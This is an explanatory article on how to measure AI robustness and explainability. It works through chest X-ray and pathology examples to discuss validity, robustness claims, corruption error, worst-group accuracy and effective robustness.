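# Standard measures of robustness and explainability for AI systems

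## What robustness and explainability scores are meant to tell us

Robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system maintains its required behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change in a specified way. Explainability is how well a specified person can understand the system's outputs or workings for a specified purpose. Regulators, buyers and researchers want to score both properties numerically and compare the scores across systems. Many measures exist, but neither property has a universally accepted one.

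Suppose a hospital is considering software to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the vendor quotes a high score. The hospital still needs to know whether the software will keep working on its own patients and machines, and whether its staff will be able to see why the software flagged a particular image.

A vendor's score can be a poor guide to how well a model will work at a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on some of the images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, and tested it on others from the same two sources. They measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with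 pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on the test images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from a network in Indiana.

The likely cause was the make-up of the pool. Some 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could score well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test. Zech and colleagues also built artificial training sets to test the effect of the imbalance. With pneumonia in 5% of patients at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on the pool and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the pool but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

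That model is old by the standards of the field, but models still tend to perform worse on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six of its studies. The size of the loss varied widely. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, while another's specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it correctly identifies) fell from 94% to 70%. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, a chest X-ray model's accuracy fell from 97.9% on its home data to 79.5% on images from another source. A hospital cannot tell from a model's score on its home data how large a loss to expect.

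### Basic terms

A model is a program that turns an input, such as an X-ray, into an output, such as a probability of pneumonia, using numbers (parameters) that a computer has fitted to example data. An AI system is the model together with the software, equipment and services around it.

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), written for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, defines accuracy as the proportion of correct decisions. This figure depends on the mix of cases. Only 1.0% of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would be 99% accurate on them but useless.

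Developers estimate accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they keep out of training. The estimate holds at a new hospital only if that hospital's data resemble the test set, and often they do not. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

A perturbation is a specified change to an input or to operating conditions, such as blurring an X-ray by a set amount or cutting off a data service the system relies on. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model fail. Anyone who tests against adversarial examples has to state a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that evidence from one type of change does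 not establish robustness to every other type. For example, a model that copes well with blurred X-rays may still fail on X-rays from a different place, such as Indiana.

The basic form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For an image, software usually draws these numbers as a heat map. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Their heat maps of individual images highlighted a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, an explanation any radiologist could understand at a glance.

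Those individual maps were also incomplete, because the researchers had adjusted them to highlight only the most influential regions. When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, almost three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A buyer who saw the token highlighted and asked the vendor to crop it out would have fixed very little.

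People use heat maps to try to explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model simple enough to read. For example, a model might multiply a patient's age, temperature and oxygen level by fixed weights, add the results and flag any total above a threshold. Staff can check the whole calculation by hand, and each item's contribution to the total is exactly its value times its weight. The pneumonia network had 6,963,081 parameters, which nobody can read, and Zech and colleagues called the methods for finding out what drove its predictions inexact.

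An interpretable model is not necessarily robust. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports tests of a breast-imaging model designed to be interpretable, alongside several baseline models, on data from two outside sources. All of the models performed worse on this data than on data from their original site, losing 0.12 AUC on average. The hospital therefore needs separate scores to answer its two questions.

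### Properties, metrics and validity

A property is the quality one wants to know about, and a metric is a procedure for measuring it as a number. For example, "keeps working in other hospitals" is a property, and the AUC on a particular set of Indiana images is a metric. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to call both "robustness".

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that separates a concept from its measurement. The evaluator starts with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word, and settles on an explicit definition. The evaluator then builds instruments, such as test data, scoring rules and instructions for human raters, and applies them to obtain measurements. In the X-ray case, the definition might be "ranks pneumonia cases equally well at hospitals that supplied no training data",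 and the instruments would be labelled images from several such hospitals and a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning practitioners often go straight from the word to the instruments. An explicit definition lets radiologists and patients' groups dispute what is being measured, which few of them could do from a scoring script alone.

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric captures the property it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for large language models, each a set of tasks with a scoring rule. They found that 78.2% of the articles presenting these benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

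One way to check whether a metric measures the property it is meant to measure is to compare its scores with those of other metrics. Two metrics for the same property should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and metrics for different properties should agree less (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly.

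Some benchmarks looked misnamed. The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known test for social bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. One BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). They caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are bad, since the concept they measure may have several parts. This may well be true of robustness. If coping with blur and resisting an attacker are different abilities, we should expect their scores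 to disagree.

Reliability, unlike validity, concerns how much a score would vary if the measurement were repeated, for instance with a fresh sample of cases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats sampling variation as a reliability problem and systematic mismeasurement as a validity problem. In the X-ray example, the 95% confidence interval was 0.927 to 0.936 for the pooled score and 0.745 to 0.885 for the Indiana score, which was less certain because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The pooled score was therefore much more reliable, but it was a much worse guide to whether the model could recognise pneumonia. More images from the same two hospitals would have made it more precise without correcting this.

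### Scales, units and the case of temperature

Scales also differ in which comparisons they allow. A nominal scale only sorts cases into kinds, such as types of failure. An ordinal scale ranks them. A radiologist who rates one explanation 4 out of 5 and another 2 prefers the first, but does not necessarily find it twice as helpful. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as kelvins, also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. Water at 20°C (293.15 K) is therefore about 3.5% hotter than water at 10°C (283.15 K), not twice as hot.

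The same mistake is easy to make with AUC. Random guessing scores 0.5, so when the AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815, the model's advantage over guessing fell from 0.431 to 0.315, a loss of about 27%. Measured against the original AUC, the loss is about 12%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a vendor or a critic could report whichever suits them.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes temperature as a construct that people "invented", with familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water. The current international scale defines fourteen calibration points, and thermometers that work on different principles agree because their makers calibrate them to it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) says temperature readings are comparable because of such physical reference points and finds that AI safety benchmarks lack this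 kind of standardisation.

Robustness and explainability have no natural reference points on which to base a scale. Even an AUC, which always falls between 0 and 1, describes a model and a test set together, so the same value can mean different things on different test sets. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, trained the same model design from the same starting point on seven collections of chest X-rays. Its average AUC ranged from 0.736 on a collection of children's X-rays to 0.905 on one from Vietnamese adults. The collections differed in their patients, their labels and the conditions to detect, and the scores alone do not show how much each difference contributed.

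### What a standard metric must deliver

For a metric to serve as a standard, it has to deliver four things:

1. The same procedure. Two competent teams who test the same system should do the same things and get nearly the same number. Current practice is a long way off. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their figures diverged by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

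2. The same meaning across systems. A given score should stand for the same amount of the property whichever system earned it. Wallach and colleagues warn that a metric with good validity in one context may lose it in another, so evaluators have to check again at each new use. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a medical comparison: nobody would accept two-year survival on one treatment set against three-year survival on another, yet they find that comparisons of attacks on AI systems commonly have this flaw.

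3. A known error. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90%. As an estimate for all similar questions, the figure has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, which gives roughly 90% ± 1.9 points at 95% confidence if the questions are a random sample. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, as ExecutiveGov reported. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

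4. Resistance to gaming. A developer should be able to raise the score only by improving the property. Test questions that leak into the training data break this rule, which is why NIST keeps the data in its new evaluation programme hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy has limits, though. The pneumonia model had never seen its test images either, and it could still profit from recognising the hospital.

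### Who wants the number, and for what

The people who ask for these scores have different decisions to make, and some of them can manage with less than a full standard.

Regulators have to decide whether a system may enter or stay on the market. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness. A pass mark is fair only if the score means the same thing for every applicant, so regulators need scores that meet all four demands at once.

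A local test can provide much of the information a buyer needs to choose between products and predict how one of them will behave on site. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a clinical trial protocol, describes a check of the trial's software on 1,092 outside X-rays. The software caught every case of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) but only 55% of cases of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). A hospital can act on figures like these even if nobody else uses the same test, and it would learn less from their average.

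Developers mostly want to know whether this month's version is better than last month's. Ranking the two versions on one fixed test is enough, provided the error is smaller than the improvement they hope to see. Researchers want to know whether a method makes models in general more robust or easier to understand. They can tolerate wide error margins, but their conclusion is wrong if the metric measures some other property.

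## Stating a robustness claim that can be tested

A hospital cannot check a vendor's claim that a system is robust until it knows what the vendor means by "robust". The word has at least four current meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing the others.

The broadest definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publish jointly as ISO/IEC. Their report on assessing neural networks defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", including hardware failures and changes in the data (ISO/IEC, 2021). According to arc42, a software-architecture site, their quality standard for AI systems uses almost the same words. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, quotes a narrower definition from 2010 that mentions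 only invalid inputs and stressful environmental conditions.

Researchers mostly work with narrower meanings:

- Stability: a small change in the input causes at most a small change in the output.
- Generalisation to new distributions: the system performs about as well after a distribution shift.
- Resistance to attack: the system still works on adversarial examples.

The program that always answers "no pneumonia" is useless, but it is perfectly stable, and no attacker can change its answer. The pneumonia model did worse in Indiana without anyone attacking it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues report in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that computer-vision researchers have even used "robustness" for ordinary performance on a held-out test set, which need not involve any change in conditions.

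### Why nobody can test "any circumstances"

A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^1888 forms, and a chest X-ray has far more pixels. The 2021 ISO/IEC report states that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance.

The literal claim is false of every real system, so more testing would not help. A black image from a faulty detector contains nothing to diagnose. Even without such cases, a model that makes any mistakes will do worse at a hospital whose patients all resemble the ones it gets wrong. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, make the point more generally by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that there is always some distribution of data on which a model's performance drops.

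*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) shows that even stability, the requirement that a system never change its answer when the input barely changes, is too strong if it must hold for every input. Suppose that whenever a model for reading handwritten digits reads an image as a 2, it must also read every image within some small fixed distance as a 2. A chain of images, each within that distance of the next, can gradually turn a 2 into a 7. If the model reads the first image as a 2, it must read the second as a 2, and so on until it reads the 7 as a 2. Only a model that calls every image a 2, or none of them, can meet the requirement.

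This proof assumes that a chain of realistic images connects any two inputs, which is plausible for digits but less obvious for X-rays. Hornischer discusses letting the safe distance vary between inputs, which turns out to be too weak, and stating the requirement in probabilities, which looks more promising. A practical test can similarly require the right answer on a stated share of cases. The claim can then still hold if the answer sometimes flips for images near the border between two answers.

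### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay stable, such as accuracy. The modifier is what changes, such as the X-ray machine. The domain is the range of changes that count, such as the three machines a hospital owns, and the tolerance is the largest movement in the target that the user will accept. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α if

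d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m and changes nothing else, and d measures how far the target then moves from its starting value. The word "every" makes this a worst-case standard. If accuracy stays steady on two machines but drops sharply on the third, the system is not robust over that domain, even if the hospital rarely uses the third machine.

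This can be tried with numbers from a kidney cancer study, *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained two types of image model, a convolutional network and a newer vision transformer, to sort kidney tumours into three subtypes. They used tissue slides from 897 patients for training and from 249 patients in Aachen for testing. They then attacked the models, using full knowledge of the parameters to alter the test images at three strengths. Even the strongest alteration was more than 80 times weaker than the level at which human observers noticed a change.

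| AUC on the Aachen slides | No attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, the convolutional network is robust only to the weak attack, while the transformer is robust to the weak and medium attacks. Neither is robust over a domain that includes the strong attack. The two models had almost identical scores without an attack.

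### Robustness of what, and to what

The user decides what to put into the formula. Tamponi and colleagues divide that decision into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

The "of what" in a robustness claim is a measure of performance, and the right measure depends on which errors do more harm. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, the share of selected videos that are harmless. A shoplifting detector may need to keep its recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, even if that means some false alarms.

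For "to what", they name three drivers that determine which perturbations matter:

- The use case covers the field, the task and the surroundings. A medical system may have to cope with patients' other illnesses, or with different scanners and radiation doses.
- The data affect the form a change can take. Images suffer from noise, blur and weather, while text suffers from typos, substituted words and changes of style.
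- The model has weaknesses of its own. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

It seems better to base a robustness claim on the intended use alone, because a buyer comparing two models has to hold both to the same claim. A tester can then use what is known about each model's weaknesses to look for violations of that claim.

Their main example compares the kidney study with one on tuberculosis. Both studies used convolutional networks to classify medical images and reported AUC before and after a change, but the tests had little in common. In *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) trained their model on most of a set of 662 X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Rather than attack the model, they compared its AUC on held-out Shenzhen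 images with its AUC on 112,120 images from the United States. The AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.705.

Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in the assumed conditions of use lead to very different tests. They argue that tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology, while X-ray software has to cope with a change of population. The comparison confirms that one kind of test cannot replace another, since the kidney network did well on an outside hospital's slides but failed under an invisible attack. It is weaker evidence about what each use requires, because pathology laboratories also change scanners and someone could tamper with an X-ray. A buyer of either product would probably want both tests, especially because *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes similar dangers for the large general-purpose models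 that pathologists now use.

The tuberculosis result is also hard to interpret, because the patients, the machines and the task all changed at once. The American images had no labels for tuberculosis, so the researchers counted any of fourteen chest abnormalities, including hernia, as positive. *An ensemble model approach for identifying pulmonary tuberculosis on chest X-ray* reports a higher score, 0.880, for a later model also trained on the Shenzhen images and tested on a different outside collection. That score measures performance on a different task, since the later model still had to tell tuberculosis from normal lungs.

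### The parts of a complete claim

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. In practice a tester needs five pieces of information. For the pneumonia software, they might read:

1. System: version 4.2 of the software, with its usual image processing and alarm threshold.
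2. Required behaviour: it flags pneumonia that two radiologists have confirmed, measured by sensitivity (the share of such cases it flags), and leaves other patients unflagged, measured by specificity.
3. Perturbation and severity: random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on a 256-shade scale, added to each X-ray.
4. Tolerated loss: sensitivity and specificity each fall by at most 3 percentage points from their values on the same X-rays without noise.
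5. Population: frontal X-rays of adults who come to this hospital's emergency department.

The claim has to name a trained version of the model, because the model's type alone isn't specific enough. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues retrained both kidney models on attacked images, the convolutional network became the more robust of the two, losing 0.022 under the strong attack while the transformer lost 0.032.

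A system's overall accuracy can change with the population it is used on, even when it treats each individual exactly as before. A draft standard on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If it gets 90% of men's sentences right and 96% of women's, its overall accuracy falls from 93% with equal numbers to 91.2% where it is used.

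The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a clinical system than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers to set the tolerance before the test, so they can't choose one to fit the result.

### Smaller drop or higher accuracy?

How a claim expresses the tolerated loss can decide which system counts as more robust. Suppose some change lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 80% and model B's from 85% to 76%. B does better if the claim limits the drop in accuracy, but A does better if the claim sets a minimum accuracy.

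| Measure | A | B | Better | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the change | 80% | 76% | A | Which model to use under the changed conditions |
| Drop in accuracy | 15 points | 9 points | B | Whether plans based on the normal score will still hold |
| Share of accuracy retained | 84% | 89% | B | Which design or training method loses less of what it had |

A is the better choice for a buyer who wants the most correct answers. It leads by 10 points before the change and by 4 points after it, so it stays ahead under any mix of the two conditions. But if the test limits the drop to 10 points, B passes and A fails.

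The drop matters to people who planned around the normal score. In every 1,000 X-rays, A makes 50 mistakes under normal conditions and 200 after the change, while B's mistakes rise from 150 to 240. A department that set aside enough staff time to catch A's 50 mistakes will be badly short of staff after the change. With B, it would have needed more staff from the start, but the change would have disrupted its plans less.

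Retained accuracy (80/95 for A, 76/85 for B) helps a researcher compare methods that start from different levels. Like the drop, it favors a system whose accuracy was low to begin with. A program that ignores the image and always gives the same answer retains 100% of its accuracy if the mix of cases stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote therefore consider an analysis of robustness meaningful only for a model that already performs well under normal conditions. A buyer can enforce this by adding a minimum score to the claim. With only a minimum of 78% after the change, A would pass and B would fail. With the 10-point limit as well, both would fail.

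B may also have passed by chance. If its two scores come from separate random samples of 1,000 X-rays, the 9-point drop has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000), or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 5.5 to 12.5 points, so the true drop could exceed the limit. Narrowing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 12,000 X-rays in each sample, though usually fewer if the tester runs the same X-rays with and without the change.

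### Does this make robustness relative to everything?

If the tester chooses the behaviour, perturbation, limit and population, "robust" might seem to mean only that a system passed a test they picked. Tamponi and colleagues deny that robustness is a fixed property of a system, so they want detailed standards for each field under the general ones.

For Freiesleben and Grote, robustness is a yes-or-no matter once the user has specified its parts. Two people who disagree about which robustness claim matters can still agree on whether a system meets a given one. Similarly, whether a watch keeps water out at 50 metres is a matter of fact, even if the same watch leaks at 200.

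Some comparisons between systems hold under many different robustness claims. A system that passes over a wide range of changes also passes over any part of that range, and one that passes with a strict tolerance also passes with a looser one. Before retraining, the kidney transformer lost less performance than the convolutional network at all three attack strengths, so at each strength it meets any limit on the loss that the convolutional network meets.

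The objection is partly right, because a vendor can run twenty tests and publish only the one its product passed. The resulting robustness claim would be true but might be useless. Whoever chooses a claim therefore has to justify it by how the system will be used, including the changes in conditions that are likely and the harm that errors could do. A hospital can protect itself by writing its own claim before looking at the vendor's results.

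## Measuring robustness to natural changes in the data

A hospital can test its robustness claim once it has written the claim down. The simplest claims are about changes not intended to fool the system, such as a new X-ray machine, a winter rise in pneumonia or a patient who moves during the exposure.

### Setting up the test

The tester starts by listing the changes to expect. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts distribution shifts into three types:

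- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a new machine produces grainier X-rays.
- Label shift: some answers become more or less common, but cases with the same answer look as they did before. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, for instance.
- Concept shift: the right answer for the same input changes, perhaps because the hospital adopts a new definition of pneumonia.

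Some changes also occur while a system is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots, separately tests how a robot handles changes present from the start of a task and changes that begin partway through, when it has to adapt and recover.

The tester then needs changed data, which can come from altering existing X-rays or collecting new ones. Altering existing X-rays is inexpensive, the correct answers are already known, and the tester controls exactly what changes. New X-rays are more realistic, but several things usually change at once, as they did when the tuberculosis model was applied to X-rays from American patients.

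New data may also simply be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, gives the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out whatever the model was trained on. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, the researchers trained one model without images from the test countries and another with some, then tested both on images from those countries. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Both models faced equally hard images, so the 13.7-point gap estimates how much the shift lowered the score.

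Testers should base the severity of each change on conditions where the system will be used. A hospital could measure the noise on its own X-rays for a month, then test at the typical level, at a level that one image in twenty exceeds, and at the level a failing detector produces. Radiologists should read a sample of images at each level to check that the noise hasn't hidden what the model is meant to find. The tester then sets the tolerated loss in performance for each condition before running the model on the original and changed data.

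### Mean corruption error

The best-known measure for altered images comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The paper introduced ImageNet-C, a set of altered test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each.

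Let E(s,c) be the share of images that a model gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error for c is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_ref(s,c),

where E_ref is the error of a reference model. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012, as the reference, so AlexNet scores 100% by definition and lower is better. They divide by its errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

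The relative form first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_ref(s,c) − E_ref(clean)].

In the earlier example, model A's accuracy fell from 95% to 80% and model B's from 85% to 76%. Suppose the lower figures are averages over the five severities of one corruption, and that a reference model's accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

| | A | B | Reference |
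|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Average error on corrupted images | 20% | 24% | 60% |
| Corruption error | 20/60 = 33% | 24/60 = 40% | 100% |
| Relative corruption error | 15/20 = 75% | 9/20 = 45% | 100% |

A does better on the plain form and B on the relative form. The same split occurs between real models. ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy when images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two designs. This slightly understates ResNet-50's robustness, since AlexNet had less accuracy to lose.

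An outdated baseline can distort the ranking of models because its error rates determine how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline would do. Suppose model C errs on 20% of noisy images and 20% of blurred ones, while model D errs on 32% and 12%. With an old baseline that errs on 80% and 40%, C averages 37.5% and D averages 35%, so D looks better. With a newer baseline that errs on 40% of both, C averages 50% and D averages 55%, so C looks better. An mCE based on AlexNet, a network from 2012, still gives little weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet had especially high error rates.

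Testers can avoid the problem by also reporting the plain average error, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. That paper also notes that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so testers should state which version they used.

### Flipped answers and behavioural tests

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made sequences in which an image changes by one tiny step at a time, for instance by sliding a pixel to the left. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes:

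FP = (neighbouring pairs with different answers) / (all neighbouring pairs).

Random noise has no natural order, so they compared each noisy image with the clean one instead. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its prediction at 15.6% of the steps when images gradually changed in scale.

Counting flips doesn't require correct labels, so a hospital can do it with any patient's X-rays. It can also reveal instability that accuracy doesn't show. Suppose model B answers only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and its accuracy falls from 85% to 76% when someone adds noise to the same X-rays. At least 9% of its answers must have changed, but as many as 39% could have, if 24% went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right.

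However, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" never flips. A tester therefore also needs cases in which the answer should change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, include such cases in CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from software engineering. The tester lists the capabilities a model needs, such as understanding negation or coping with typos, and writes up to three types of test for each:

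- Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- Directional expectation tests make a change that should push the answer a known way. Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive.

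Each test has its own failure rate. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment analysis service failed 76.4% of one set of negation cases, 20.8% of the location swap cases and 34.6% of the cases that added a negative phrase. A research model with 94.8% accuracy on a standard test failed only 3.8% of the typo cases, but it failed 54.8% of cases such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No."

Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it shows a developer what to fix. The minimum functionality tests measure competence rather than robustness, since they do not change an input. An average over all the tests would mean little, because it would depend on how many tests someone wrote for each capability.

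### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group that the tester has defined in advance:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g).

The groups might be hospitals, machines or kinds of patient. One of the WILDS datasets contains online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or harmless. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy separately for the toxic and the harmless comments that mentioned each of eight demographic identities. Their standard model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. A training method that concentrated on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

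A claim that a model is robust to every condition in a range requires a minimum like this one, because an average can hide a condition under which the model fails. Suppose a model errs on 10% of images under 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions and on 90% under motion blur. Its average error is only 15.3%, but it would be useless to a hospital that takes many X-rays at the bedside, where patients often move.

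The lowest group accuracy tends to come from whichever group was unluckiest in the sample. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 16 groups, and the tester has 50 cases from each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 82% on average. Small groups therefore need more cases, and the report should give an interval for each group's accuracy. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues instead used the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers, which was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. A percentile depends less on one unlucky reviewer, but it doesn't show how badly the model serves the reviewers below it.

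### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate this general advantage from robustness. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard ImageNet models on the usual test set against their accuracy on shifted data, and fitted a trend. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that trend:

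ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data).

Here β is the trend's prediction. Researchers usually fit a straight line after converting each accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), so that

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b,

where w and b come from models without special training for robustness. With w = 0.47 and b = 0.12, the trend predicts about 82% for model A and 72% for model B. Their effective robustness is then 80 − 82 = −2 points and 76 − 72 = +4 points. A leads by 4 points on the shifted data, but its higher normal accuracy should have given it a lead of 10.

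A treatment meant to make a model more robust can raise its effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both kinds of data. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the accuracy on shifted data after the treatment minus the accuracy before it. If B were A retrained to be more robust, its relative robustness would be 76 − 80 = −4 points. They found this pattern in models trained to resist attacks. On a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, effective robustness averaged +6.7 points but relative robustness averaged −8.5.

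Effective robustness also depends on the models used to fit the trend. If a trend fitted to other models predicted 78% for A and 68% for B, A would score +2 and B +8, and both would look robust. B would still score higher than A as long as the prediction for A was more than 4 points above the prediction for B.

The choice of standard test can change which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust than the other when the standard test came from the other group's dataset, because it did relatively badly on that test. The low score reduced the accuracy that the trend predicted for it on shifted data, which made its actual results there look impressive.

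Shi and colleagues suggest predicting from both standard accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

They applied this to models trained on images from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web. The correction reduced the models' average effective robustness to zero, from 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only standard test. It only works if the tester knows what each model was trained on, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

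The trend may not be a straight, rising line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped pattern in data that contain a misleading shortcut, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that enough wrong labels in the training data can make the trend slope downwards. A tester should plot the models before reporting a distance from the line.

### From synthetic to natural shifts

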